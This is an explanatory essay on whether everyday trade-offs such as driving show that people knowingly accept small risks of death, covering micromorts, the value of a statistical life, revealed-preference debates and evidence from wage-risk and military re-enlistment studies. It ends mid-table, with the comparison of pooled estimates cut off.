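# Do everyday trade-offs show that people accept a known risk of death, and what follows for risk regulation?

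## The argument from everyday risks

Someone who drives 100 miles because the train would take an hour longer runs a slightly higher risk of dying to save that hour. People constantly make similar trades when they take dangerous jobs that pay better, leave optional safety equipment off a new car, or oppose rules that would slow them down. Many economists and some philosophers conclude that people accept a small risk of death for the sake of other goods, and that governments may therefore leave some deaths unprevented when preventing them would cost too much. Agencies that build roads and regulate pollution routinely use a version of this argument.

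Risks this small are usually measured in micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. According to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, 100 miles of driving carries 1.1 micromorts. A driver who made a 200-mile round trip every week would cover 10,400 miles a year and run a yearly risk of about 1 in 8,700. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a lower estimate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, but the first half of a year is usually safer than the second, so the full-year rate is the better guide.

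These averages don't give any particular driver's risk. The headline rate counts everyone who dies in a crash, including pedestrians. The occupant-only rates in NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* are 1.05 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for passenger cars and 0.63 for light trucks, which include SUVs, pickups and vans. Many vehicles carry more than one person, so the risk to each occupant is lower still. Risk also depends heavily on habits such as wearing a seat belt. About 91% of adults in front seats wear one, yet among car and light-truck occupants who died in 2024 and whose belt use was known, 48% were not wearing one. State rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. "About one micromort" is the right order of magnitude for the trip, but a driver would have to do some work to get a better figure for herself.

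### Three separate claims

The argument moves from what people do to what governments may do, and it contains three claims:

- The behaviour claim: people take small risks of death for other goods, such as time, money or comfort.
- The attitude claim: people knowingly accept those risks.
- The policy claim: governments may therefore leave some preventable deaths unprevented.

The behaviour claim is hard to dispute in this general form. In *Measuring the Value of a Statistical Life*, a survey of the economics, Ashenfelter (2006) points out that everyone takes some risks that they could avoid by spending time or money. Anyone who does so sets a rate of exchange between wealth and the chance of death, "whether we like it or not". Measuring that rate is harder. For instance, drivers go faster on roads that are already safe, so a simple comparison of fast and slow roads shows very little about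 how much danger people will accept to save a minute.

The exchange exists even if the driver never thought about dying, so her behaviour cannot settle the attitude claim. To accept a risk knowingly, a person needs some idea of its size and some way of avoiding it. A driver who has no train to take instead, or a worker with only one job offer, may take a risk without accepting it in any morally relevant sense. Ashenfelter thinks most people have some sense of the dangers of driving but doubts that they understand extreme risks well. Nearly everyone relies on a doctor to assess medical risks, and many environmental risks are hard even for experts to quantify.

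Ashenfelter also argues that a choice based on a mistaken belief about risk still reveals a preference, provided the analyst knows what the person believed. Suppose a driver values an hour at $20 and thinks her trip carries a tenth of a micromort. An analyst using the official rate of one micromort would conclude that she accepts that risk for $20. But she accepted only a tenth of it, and might have taken the train if she had known the true figure. This helps economists only if they can find out what people believed, which Ashenfelter concedes may be very difficult.

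The policy claim needs further support, because a government decides for people who have not agreed to the risk. The driver who takes a micromort to save an hour gets the hour, but a pedestrian in her path is put at risk without saving any time. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives some idea of how much road danger falls on other people. It reports that 7,080 pedestrians died in 2024, and that only 920 of the 5,340 people who died in crashes involving large trucks were in the trucks. These counts do not establish who caused the crashes. Philosophers use the term risk imposition for an act or policy that exposes other people to a chance of harm. Accepting a risk to oneself does not justify imposing it on someone else, and is at most evidence of what others might agree to on similar terms.

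It is also unclear whose attitude to risk a government should go by. Ashenfelter argues that a democracy will normally want the preferences of somebody near the middle. The people whose choices economists can observe are often not near the middle. Workers who take a dangerous job for modest extra pay may well be the ones who mind the danger least, in which case their extra pay understates what everybody else would want for the same risk.

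A version of the policy claim might be true even if the attitude claim were false. Ashenfelter imagines a city that could make three streets safer, at a cost of $3 million, $1 million and $500,000 for each death prevented. With a budget of $1.5 million, the city will fix the two cheaper streets and leave the third alone. Some preventable deaths will then occur because money is limited, whatever drivers think about their own risks. Their attitudes matter when the city decides whether to enlarge the budget. If the people at risk would together pay more than $3 million to prevent one more death, the city is spending too little on safety. If they would pay less, the city can defend leaving the third street alone as what they would want, but only if they understood the risk. Philosophers more often make the argument with speed limits, where a whole population gets faster travel and some of its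 members die.

### Statistical and identified deaths

The death that the city fails to prevent on the third street is a statistical death, meaning one expected death spread over many people, with no victim known in advance. A risk of 1 in 100,000 to each of 100,000 people is also one statistical death. "Expected" means on average. If the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, about the same chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance of two or more deaths. An identified death is the death of a particular person known before the decision.

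The economist Thomas Schelling thought that people respond very differently to a threat to one particular person's life than to a small rise in deaths among many. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), he imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and predicted that small donations would swamp the post office. If people heard instead that Massachusetts hospitals would decline without a sales tax, and that slightly more patients would die as a result, he expected few to cry or give money.

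This observation about sympathy leaves open whether the difference is justified. In the lecture *How to value a person's life*, the philosopher John Broome starts from the view that a risk is bad in proportion to its probability and to the badness of what might happen. It follows that exposing each of 10,000 similar people to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is as bad as exposing one person to certain death, though Broome later qualifies this on grounds of fairness. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf 2013) credits Joanne Linnerooth with a related worry. Particular people will die in the end, so a government that values the risks at less than the lives they add up to would seem to be biased against health.

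### The value of a statistical life

Economists have two main ways to estimate how much people value a reduction in risk. They can infer revealed preferences from what people do, such as buying a smoke detector, or ask about stated preferences in a survey. Surveys are easy to run and can cover risks for which real choices are hard to observe, but the questions are hypothetical, and respondents might act differently with real money at stake. Either method can measure willingness to pay, the most a person would give up for a reduction in risk, or willingness to accept, the least a person would take to bear more risk. The price of a smoke detector is evidence of willingness to pay, and extra wages for hazardous work are evidence of willingness to accept.

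The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one statistical death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it with one sum in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying over the next year. Removing the risk prevents one expected death among them, and together they would pay:

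$100 × 100,000 = $10 million

The VSL in this example is therefore $10 million. It is calculated by dividing the money by the change in risk, so one micromort is worth $10. If the train is treated as riskless, a driver who faces 1.1 micromorts is better off taking the car if the hour is worth more than $11 to her. Her choice looks quite sensible, which is part of the argument's appeal, but it isn't evidence that she did this calculation.

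The $10 million in the example is the total of many people's $100 payments, not the price of a person. EPA states explicitly that such a total does not estimate what any individual or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The method does not work for certain death. Ashenfelter notes that people would give up all their wealth to avoid it, so their valuation has no upper bound. The textbook chapter *Life and Death Choices* illustrates the difficulty with two cases. A robber with a gun who takes the $1,000 in your pocket learns only that your life is worth at least $1,000 to you. If a rich benefactor offered $10 billion to your estate in exchange for your life, you would, like most people, presumably refuse that and any larger sum. The figure also does not apply to large gambles. A person who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk has not shown that she would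 take $5 million to face a one-in-two chance of death.

EPA has proposed renaming the "value of a statistical life" the "value of mortality risk reduction" and reporting it in dollars per one-in-a-million risk, because the older name suggests a price on individual lives. The change would not affect the data, the theory, or the total benefits that EPA calculates for a given policy.

Governments use the VSL in cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's total costs and benefits in money. If the VSL is $10 million and there are no other benefits, a rule that costs $8 million for each statistical death it prevents will pass. A rule that costs $15 million will fail, and a government that follows the result will let those deaths happen. EPA acknowledges that even when a policy passes, some people usually gain and others lose. Passing means that the gainers could in principle compensate the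 losers, but the test does not require them to. The test also does not account for how costs and benefits are distributed across the population, so EPA treats it as one of several inputs, along with ethical concerns and the practicalities of enforcement.

### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

Before Schelling, courts and some economists used the human capital method, which values a life by the earnings lost to death. This method places little or no value on the life of a retired person or an unpaid homemaker, and it ignores how much the person valued being alive.

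Banzhaf traces the search for something better to the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. In 1950 RAND's analysts recommended attacking the Soviet Union with large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller bombers. In their model, they gave the crews' lives a weight of zero. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists began to ask what should replace the zero. Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, offered one answer in a 1963 dissertation written under Schelling. He calculated that the Air Force's investment in an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber implied a value of at least $1.17 million to $9 million per life, depending on the assumptions. Carlson also recorded that pilots took about $2,280 in extra pay for an added yearly probability of death between 0.00232 and 0.00464. He did not divide the pay by the risk, which would have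 given $491,000 to $983,000 per statistical death. At the time, economists saw no clear connection between the pilots' trade-offs, which were about risk, and the Air Force's, which were about lives.

Schelling made the connection in the 1968 essay, which came out of a Brookings Institution conference on public spending. He asked what it is worth to reduce the probability of death, and set aside the worth of human life as too "awesome" a question for economists. His answer to "Worth to whom?" was the people who may die, so officials should add up the trade-offs those people make or say they would make. This gave private choices about risk a new public role, and it made the quality of those choices, including how well people understand the risks, a matter for policy.

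The economist W. Kip Viscusi later used Schelling's concept to settle a dispute inside the US government, as Marketplace (2019) recounts. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration wanted employers to label dangerous chemicals and keep safety instructions on hand, but the Office of Management and Budget thought the rule was not worth what it would cost companies.

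## What a choice about a small risk can reveal

To find the trade-offs that Schelling wanted officials to add up, economists need a model of how people choose. They usually use expected utility theory, in which a person gives each possible outcome a score (its utility), multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. According to *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Andersson and Treich, 2009), the economists Jacques Drèze (1962) and Michael Jones-Lee (1974) introduced the version for mortality risk that most of the field still uses.

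### The formula

The model covers a single period, say a year. A person has wealth w and a probability p of dying. If she lives, her wealth gives her utility u(w). If she dies, the money goes to her heirs, and v(w) is the value she places on leaving it to them. Her expected utility is:

(1 − p) × u(w) + p × v(w)

Now raise her risk by a tiny amount, dp. Her expected utility falls by (u − v) × dp, because she is slightly more likely to end up with v instead of u. To make up for this, give her a small sum, dw. An extra dollar is worth u′ to her if she lives and v′ if she dies, so the money raises her expected utility by ((1 − p)u′ + pv′) × dw. She is exactly compensated when the gain equals the loss:

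VSL = dw/dp = (u − v) / ((1 − p)u′ + pv′)

The top of the fraction is how much better it is for her to be alive with her wealth than to die and leave it behind. The bottom is what one more dollar is worth to her on average, before she knows whether she will live. Dividing one by the other turns the loss from dying into dollars, so the scale used for utility doesn't matter. (Andersson and Treich write p for the chance of surviving, so the two weights are the other way round in their version.)

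Economists usually assume that a person would rather be alive than dead at any level of wealth, that she values an extra dollar more if she lives than if she dies, and that she values it no more as she gets richer. These assumptions imply that her value of a statistical life (VSL) is always positive and rises with wealth, since a richer person has more to lose and misses the money less. Her VSL also rises with the risk she already faces, because someone who will probably die soon has little reason to hold on to her money. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect.

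### A person with $1 million

Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, use a simple case in which utility is the square root of wealth and money left to heirs adds no utility. A person with $1 million has a utility of 1,000 if she is alive, and one more dollar adds 0.0005. If her risk of death is close to zero, her VSL is 1,000 / 0.0005, or $2 million.

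The same assumptions also determine her choices about larger risks. The most she would pay to remove a risk p is the amount that makes being safe with less money just as good as keeping the money and the risk, so her willingness to pay is w(2p − p²). If she starts out safe, the least she would accept to take on the risk is the amount that makes the gamble as good as her present position, so her willingness to accept is w(1/(1 − p)² − 1).

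| Risk of death | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would take to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $199.99 | $200.03 |
| 1 in 100 | $19,900 | $20,304 |
| 1 in 10 | $190,000 | $234,568 |
| 1 in 2 | $750,000 | $3,000,000 |
| 9 in 10 | $990,000 | $99,000,000 |
| Certain death | $1,000,000 | No sum is enough |

At 1 in 10,000 both amounts are about $200, and dividing $200 by the risk gives the VSL of $2 million. For risks this small, it hardly matters whether an economist measures willingness to pay or willingness to accept. At 1 in 2 the gap is huge, because her wealth limits what she can pay, while the sum she demands grows without limit as death becomes certain.

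Hammitt and Treich explain the growth by comparing successive increases in risk. In this example, she would accept a 1 in 4 risk of death for $777,778, but she would need another $2,222,222 to go from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2. By then she is less likely to survive to spend the money, and she is already richer, so each further dollar is worth less to her.

So a person can take $200 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and refuse any sum for certain death without contradicting herself. She can also drive to work and consistently say that her life is priceless. Broome objects that a project's approval should not depend on whether anyone knows who will die, but his objection concerns imposing risks on others. Refusing any sum for certain death depends on the assumption that she gets nothing from leaving money behind. A person who cared enough about her children's inheritance might accept a benefactor's offer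 of $10 billion to her estate, which is also consistent with the model.

The $2 million comes from assuming the square root and is not an estimate of anybody's actual VSL. Andersson and Treich give a more general formula in which VSL, at low risk, equals w/(1 − γ), where γ is a number from 0 up to 1 that measures how quickly extra money loses its value. The square root corresponds to γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the same $1 million of wealth gives a VSL of $10 million. In every case the VSL is at least as large as w. Andersson and Treich therefore suggest that the old human capital method, which would value this person at her lifetime earnings, may undervalue preventing deaths. But the theory doesn't determine γ, so the number has to come from observation.

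### What a single choice shows

A single choice rarely gives a number. Grüne-Yanoff (2009), in *Mismeasuring the value of statistical life*, imagines a worker with three job offers that differ only in pay and danger. They pay $25,000, $28,000 and $30,000, with yearly risks of one, two and three micromorts. If she takes the middle job, she was willing to accept one more micromort for $3,000 but not a further one for $2,000. Her price for a micromort is somewhere between those figures, which would make her VSL $2 billion to $3 billion. (The wages are invented, and no real worker is known to be this cautious.)

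Most everyday choices set only an upper or a lower limit on the value a person places on avoiding a risk. Suppose someone values an hour at $20 and drives to save an hour, at a risk of 1.1 micromorts, and nothing else affects her choice. She then values avoiding a micromort at less than about $18, which puts her VSL below about $18 million. Her choice sets no lower limit, because a driver who didn't care whether she lived would do the same. Safety purchases such as bicycle helmets set only a lower limit, since they show that the protection was worth at least its price to the buyer.

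Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, make a more general version of this point. Even when a rational person knows exactly what she will get, her choice shows only that she likes it at least as much as the other options she had. They do not expect much progress in learning a population's preferences from observed choices, and think it more promising to ask people what they would choose in many hypothetical situations. But they are concerned with the full range of preferences in a population, while economists estimating a VSL need only the rate at which people trade money for safety near their current levels of both. A market that offers many slightly different combinations of price and safety can narrow down that rate.

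### Choice, preference and belief

A more basic problem is that we can't infer a person's preferences from her choices without knowing what she believed. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a preference is a person's ranking of options in light of everything that matters to her, and that it leads to a choice only in combination with her beliefs. People with the same preferences but different beliefs can therefore choose differently. A driver who knows the risk and one who thinks there is none may make the same trip, but only the first knowingly accepts the danger.

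Some economists have tried to avoid this problem by defining preference as choice. Under this definition, preferring the car to the train just means never taking the train when the car is available, so the claim about attitudes would add very little to the claim about behaviour. Hausman argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. The idea still has defenders, including the philosopher Johanna Thoma, but Beck argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that the recent philosophical defences of it fail.

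An economist can estimate a VSL without this definition, by accepting that preferences are states of mind and treating choices as evidence of them. Hausman considers it sensible to explain choices by preferences, beliefs and constraints, and thinks this is close to what economists already do. Lehtinen (2013), reviewing Hausman's work, points out that choices give reliable information about preferences if beliefs and constraints are reasonably well known. Andersson and Treich, like Ashenfelter, think analysts should in principle use the risks people believed they faced. I think the philosophers and the economists agree more here than the phrase "revealed preference" suggests.

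### Four conditions for reading a preference off a choice

An economist can treat a choice as a sign of how someone values her own safety only if that person knows the risk, has real alternatives, weighs the risk consistently, and bears it herself.

Studies of actual behaviour usually record what people chose but not what they believed about the risk. Andersson and Treich note that analysts typically assume people's beliefs are right on average. The evidence for this is mixed. People tend to overestimate small risks of death and underestimate large ones. For road deaths, one study Andersson and Treich cite found that the median person's estimate matched the calculated risk, while another found that men underestimated their own risk and women on average did not. If analysts use the true risk, the VSL will be too low for drivers who underestimate that risk and too high for buyers who overestimate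 how much danger a safety device removes.

A choice also depends on what is available. In Hausman's textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, someone who prefers bread to a banana takes the banana because she can't have the bread. Similarly, a worker who takes the only job on offer shows only that she prefers it to no job. The options that count are the ones the person thought she had, so a commuter who has never heard of the early train isn't rejecting it when she takes a later one.

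In the model, consistency means that removing a risk of 2 in 10,000 should be worth almost exactly twice as much to a person as removing a risk of 1 in 10,000. If she would pay $200 to remove either one, her VSL is $1 million when calculated from the larger risk and $2 million when calculated from the smaller. Andersson and Treich report that survey answers often fail this test, and that in some rival theories of choice people can give probabilities more or less than their proportional weight.

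Grüne-Yanoff considers the possibility that people cannot compare a risk of death with other goods, and so choose erratically. He thinks this must be the exception, because our ancestors would not have survived without evaluating risks fairly well, and because people get plenty of practice with familiar choices such as jobs and cars. This argument is reasonable for large dangers but much weaker for a risk of one in a million, since somebody who misjudges such a small risk will almost always survive and learn nothing from the mistake.

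The last condition is needed because u and v describe the chooser's own life and death. A parent who buys a safer car is also protecting her children, so the price she pays overstates what she would spend to protect only herself. A speeding driver's choice is also hard to interpret, because pedestrians bear part of the danger.

### Governing by other people's preferences

Even a choice that meets all four conditions gives a government evidence about only one person in one situation. Grüne-Yanoff asks whether VSLs inferred from behaviour can guide what he calls vicarious governance, in which officials set aside their own valuation of risk and act on the citizens' valuation. Under its rule, a government should change a risk of death only if the beneficiaries value the change enough to bear its cost. He doesn't dispute this rule, but he argues that the VSL, as economists measured and used it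 in 2009, doesn't provide what the rule requires. He wants to improve the measure or restrict its use rather than scrap it.

Grüne-Yanoff also sets aside some familiar objections, including that people's choices may not be good for them. A son may follow his father into the mines out of family loyalty, whatever he thinks of the danger. Grüne-Yanoff replies that vicarious governance aims to give people what they want, which may differ from what is best for them. He thinks governments should not use the VSL where preferences are badly informed or unstable.

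Grüne-Yanoff's own first objection is to using a VSL from one setting in another. When the US Food and Drug Administration required food labels to list trans fats, it valued the deaths prevented with a VSL estimated from wages. Deaths at work are mostly sudden accidents, while a bad diet causes slow disease decades later, and people may not value avoiding the two equally. Workers in dangerous jobs may also have grown used to danger. Grüne-Yanoff would prefer a separate VSL for each kind of risk, taken from a similar market if one exists. He cites a legal scholar's complaint that EPA used wages to value clean drinking water even though people buy bottled water partly for safety. Where there is no similar market, he would ask people directly.

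At least some economists agree. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life*, an article in an environmental economics journal, says it is misguided to seek a single VSL and that estimates should reflect the type of risk and the people affected. This objection therefore counts more against the common practice of using a single VSL than against the concept.

Averaging is harder to fix. Suppose a rule would remove a 1 in 100,000 risk from each of 100,000 people at a cost of $50 each. The reduction is worth $20 to each of 60,000 people and $120 to each of the other 40,000. The total value is $6 million and the cost is $5 million, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test. But it would lose a referendum by 60,000 votes to 40,000. Defenders of the VSL sometimes compare it to "one person, one vote", and Grüne-Yanoff answers that a majority vote at least gives the majority what it voted for. He thinks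 averaging is legitimate only if citizens have agreed to it, and that otherwise it is just a technical default.

An economist can reply that a vote doesn't measure how much people care. If the government charged each person in the first group $15 and each person in the second $102.50, it would still raise $5 million and everyone would be better off. Andersson and Treich show that the average VSL is the right standard when a government can tailor taxes like this and when the people who gain the most safety don't have unusually high or low VSLs. But they concede that governments lack the information and power to set such taxes, and that the second condition is unlikely to hold. Without tailored taxes, 60,000 people pay $50 for something they value at $20, and it is hard to say the government is acting on their behalf.

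Grüne-Yanoff also argues that the people most exposed to a risk should count for more. Sharp crash barriers mainly hurt motorcyclists, but an average over all road users mostly reflects people the barriers will never injure. Jones-Lee estimated that ignoring the link between exposure and preferences would inflate the VSL by at most 20%. That is small compared with the other uncertainties, since the road-safety estimates that Andersson and Treich collected range from $150,000 to about $36 million in 2005 dollars.

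His most technical objection is that a VSL estimated from wages may not match the trade-off any worker would accept. Economists plot each worker's wage against their risk and fit a line through the points. Suppose Ann earns $50,000 at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and Beth earns $51,000 at 2 in 10,000. The line between them implies a VSL of $10 million. Yet each might accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk for only $300, which implies a VSL of $3 million.

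In standard economic theory, Ann would take Beth's job if she could get it, because it pays $1,000 more and she needs only $300. If workers can move freely, each ends up where the extra pay for slightly more danger is exactly what she requires, and the slope of the line then measures the average worker's trade-off. Grüne-Yanoff's case works only if something keeps Ann out of Beth's job, such as a skill she lacks and the data don't record. He suggests following the same workers as their risks change, though in 2009 he knew of no research that did so. Whether a wage-based VSL measures anybody's preferences depends on how freely similar workers can move between safer and riskier jobs, and on how well the data record the differences between workers who can't.

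## Evidence from pay for dangerous work

Economists have estimated the value of a statistical life (VSL) from wages more often than from any other source. Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, argues that wages are a trustworthy source because researchers have solid data on both pay and deaths at work, and because taking a job is a real decision with real consequences.

*The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) credits Adam Smith with the idea that employers must pay people more to take risky jobs. In 1976 the economists Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen turned this idea into a formal model, in which employers differ in how much safety costs them and workers differ in how much they mind danger. A logging company would have to spend far more than an insurance company to make its workplace equally safe, so it offers higher pay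 instead and attracts the workers who mind danger least. As a result, riskier jobs pay more across the market.

### From wages to a value of a statistical life

A researcher starts with a survey that records each worker's pay, occupation, industry, education and so on. She matches each worker to the official death rate for people in the same occupation and industry. Then she runs a regression, which estimates how pay varies with risk among workers who are otherwise alike:

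log(hourly pay) = a + b × risk + c × other characteristics + error

Because the equation uses the logarithm of pay, b is roughly the proportion by which pay rises with each extra unit of risk. If risk is measured in deaths a year per 100,000 workers and b is 0.002, pay is 0.2% higher for each extra death per 100,000. Someone who earns $25 an hour for 2,000 hours makes $50,000 a year, and 0.2% of that is $100. Dividing $100 by the extra risk of 1 in 100,000 gives a VSL of $10 million.

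That is close to the standard method's estimates. Viscusi and the economist Joseph Aldy reviewed the field in 2003, and Greenberg and colleagues put the median for US wage studies in that review at about $10 million in 2019 dollars. But the figure depends on a very small difference in pay. If half of the 0.2% were compensation for noise or night shifts, the true VSL would be $5 million.

The risk figures are also crude. Lee and Taylor (2017), in *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job*, point out that most researchers have had only national death rates for broad groups of jobs, which hide the differences between careful and careless employers. Using each workplace's own record doesn't solve the problem, because deaths are rare. In the dangerous manufacturing industries they studied, 27.7 workers per 100,000 died each year. At that rate, a plant with 45 employees, the average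 in their data, would have one death about every 80 years. Its recorded death rate would be zero in almost every year and 1 in 45 in the year when somebody died. Random errors like these pull b towards zero. When Lee and Taylor ran ordinary regressions on their plants, some versions gave a VSL below $50,000 and others above $100 million.

### Differences between workers and between employers

Surveys don't record everything that makes a worker valuable. Someone with good judgement can earn more in any job, and may give up some of that extra pay for a safer one. Dangerous jobs then go to people who would earn less anywhere, which hides part of the extra pay for danger and makes the estimated VSL too low. But some people are good at avoiding accidents. If dangerous jobs attract them and employers pay for that skill, the estimate counts some of that pay as pay for danger, and the VSL is too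 high.

One remedy is to follow the same people over time and see how their pay changes when their risk changes, so that any fixed trait does not affect the estimate. *How Unobservable Productivity Biases the Value of a Statistical Life* applies this method to five waves of survey data. Its simpler model gives VSL estimates of $5.3 million to $6.7 million. Ignoring the differences between people made the VSL too high, which fits the idea that dangerous jobs attract people with a skill for safety. But Lee and Taylor cite other research in which allowing for how workers sort themselves into jobs raised the VSL by about $9 million, so the correction can raise or lower the VSL.

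Another remedy is to compare spouses, as *Birds of a Feather* does, since people often marry someone with similar traits. Subtracting one spouse's pay and risk from the other's removes whatever they have in common. Among couples in full-time work between 1996 and 2002, this gave a VSL of $9 million to $13 million in 2016 dollars. Spouses can still differ in the skills that matter at work.

Following people from job to job has its own problem, because a new job usually means a new employer. Suppose a welder moves from a small workshop to a large factory. Her yearly risk of death falls by 1 in 10,000, for which she would give up $800 in pay. But the factory pays everyone $3,800 more than the workshop did, so her pay rises by $3,000 overall. A researcher who saw only the changes in her pay and risk would calculate a VSL of minus $30 million, when the true figure is $8 million.

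Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, examined this problem with data on all jobs in Brazil from 2003 to 2010. They found that the usual ways of following workers made the downward bias worse. They address this by accounting for differences between workplaces as well as between workers, so that the factory's generally higher pay no longer counts against the danger premium. Researchers following US workers have found a fall in the VSL and attributed it to skill, but some of that fall could come from this bias instead.

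### Randomized safety inspections

The best way to avoid these problems would be to change the danger of some workplaces at random and measure what happens to pay. Lee and Taylor studied something close to such an experiment. Between 1987 and 1997, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration chose plants at random within 20 high-risk manufacturing industries and inspected them without warning. Plants had to correct most violations within 30 days. Lee and Taylor linked the inspection records to confidential census data on 65,700 plants and compared inspected plants with uninspected ones in the same industry, state and year.

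After an inspection, the death rate fell by about 1.4 per 10,000 production workers, or roughly half. Production workers' wages were 2% to 3% lower than they would otherwise have been. In one version of the estimate, each 1 in 10,000 reduction in risk lowered pay by 20 cents an hour, or $400 over a 2,000-hour year. This gives a VSL of $4 million in 1997 dollars. In 2016 dollars, the estimates from wages alone were $5.7 million to $7.0 million, and including fringe benefits raised the VSL to $9.4 million. The pay of clerical staff and managers, who face less danger, didn't change significantly.

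I think this is the strongest evidence that employers pay more for dangerous work, but the exact figure is less certain. Lee and Taylor had no data on nonfatal injuries at each plant. Inspections that prevent deaths presumably prevent these injuries too, so part of the fall in pay may reflect fewer injuries, which would make the VSL too high. Inspections also reduced production workers' output by about 10%, and employers might pay less for that reason. The estimates were similar with and without a control for productivity, which suggests that lower output was not the main cause of the fall in pay.

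The result bears on a wider disagreement about the method. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, argues that estimates of extra pay have had persistent problems with credibility. He says that following workers over time reduced the bias from unrecorded skill but revealed other biases, caused by obstacles to changing jobs and by the way people move between employers. Viscusi has responded to criticism by refining the method. He and his co-authors have followed workers over time, and in his 2018 review he emphasizes studies that use the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a more reliable source of risk data.

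Lee and Taylor's results partly support both Viscusi and Lavetti. Their randomized test still found a wage premium for dangerous work, and their estimate of the value of a statistical life is near the middle of the conventional range, as Viscusi would expect. But standard regressions on the same plants gave very unstable estimates, the problem Lavetti worries about. It seems reasonable to be confident that the premium exists and much less confident in any single standard regression.

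### Soldiers who could leave

Greenberg and colleagues studied US soldiers deciding whether to re-enlist, who had an unusually good idea of the danger. The Army may offer soldiers near the end of their first term a cash bonus to sign up again. The bonus depends on occupation, rank and time served, and soldiers can't negotiate it. Between 2002 and 2010, the Army announced changes to its bonuses more than 90 times. The risk also changed because of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, with the expected death rate over a four-year term rising from 2.06 per 1,000 soldiers in 2002 to 9.26 in 2007.

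Greenberg and colleagues used records of 429,375 soldiers to estimate how money and danger affected the decision to reenlist. In their preferred model, an extra $1,000 raised the probability of reenlisting by 0.46 percentage points, and an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death over four years lowered it by 0.26 points. A bonus of about $565 would therefore offset the effect of the extra risk on reenlistment, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $565,000. Across their models, the average VSL was generally between $500,000 and $900,000 in 2019 dollars, about a tenth of the usual civilian figure.

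Part of the explanation is probably that people who volunteer for the Army mind danger less than others do. The soldiers were also young, averaging 24, but youth alone can't account for the gap. Banzhaf cites civilian estimates by Aldy and Viscusi in which the VSL is $4.6 million at age 18 and peaks at $10.6 million at 46. The Army also raised bonuses where it was short of people, but this can't explain the gap either, because it would make soldiers look less responsive to money than they were and so make the VSL too high.

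The VSL also varied widely among soldiers. At a four-year risk of 8 in 1,000, it was $374,000 for men in combat jobs and $2.8 million for men in other jobs. For men in combat jobs, it rose from $180,000 at a risk of 1 in 1,000 to about $2 million at 24 in 1,000. This rise fits Thaler and Rosen's theory, but it partly reflects Greenberg and colleagues' requirement that each further increase in risk be at least as unwelcome as the last.

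Greenberg and colleagues also applied their estimates to body armour that cost $760 a set and reduced deaths by about 15%. In 2005, male truck drivers faced a four-year risk of death of 7.8 in 1,000 and would have paid $3,194 for the armour. Infantrymen faced a higher risk, 11.3 in 1,000, but would have paid only $725. On these figures, the best policy was to give the armour to the truck drivers and offer the infantry bigger bonuses. An army might reject that advice even if it trusted the estimates. A government that follows people's own trade-offs will spend less on protecting those who are most willing to accept danger, even if they face the highest risk.

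These soldiers come closer than most workers to accepting a risk knowingly. About 61% of them had already deployed to a combat zone, the deaths were public, and more than half of those eligible chose to leave. The estimated value of a statistical life (VSL) also stayed much the same under 18 other assumptions about how soldiers judged their future risk. But Greenberg and colleagues had no record of what each soldier believed, and relied partly on informal conversations to confirm that soldiers knew the death rates. If some soldiers hadn't noticed the danger rising, the estimate is too low.

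### Why pooled estimates differ

Economists often combine the many available estimates, but published estimates aren't a fair sample of all those that researchers have produced. Economists expect danger to raise pay, so a researcher who finds that it lowers pay may distrust the result and never publish it. An imprecise study is then more likely to be published if its estimate happens to be high.

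A similar bias can arise when reviewers choose which estimates to include. A true VSL below zero is implausible, but imprecise studies will sometimes produce negative estimates by chance, just as they will sometimes produce estimates that are much too high. Leaving out only the negative ones raises the average. Banzhaf reports that Kochi, Hubbell and Kramer (2006) left them out of their main analysis, and that their average fell by 24% when they put them back.

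In his 2018 review, Viscusi tried to correct for selective publication by checking whether less precise estimates tend to be higher, then predicting what a perfectly precise study would find. The corrected VSL was $6.7 million using all 818 estimates in his sample, and $4.7 million using only the best estimate from each study, with the most reliable risk data and recommended methods. Applying the recommended methods to the whole sample gave $12.3 million, so the result depends heavily on choices made after the correction.

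Mrozek and Taylor (2002) also tried to predict what each study would have found with better methods, such as controlling for a worker's occupation, union membership and risk of injury. They took account, too, of how finely each study distinguished between industries. This matters because some industries pay all their workers well, and a researcher can mistake that for pay for danger. Viscusi and Aldy (2003) made no such adjustment in the average that Banzhaf uses, and it is higher. Robinson and Hammitt (2016) took another approach and selected nine studies, three of them surveys. Banzhaf converted all the results to 2019 dollars:

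| Review | Evidence | Central VSL |
|---|---|---|
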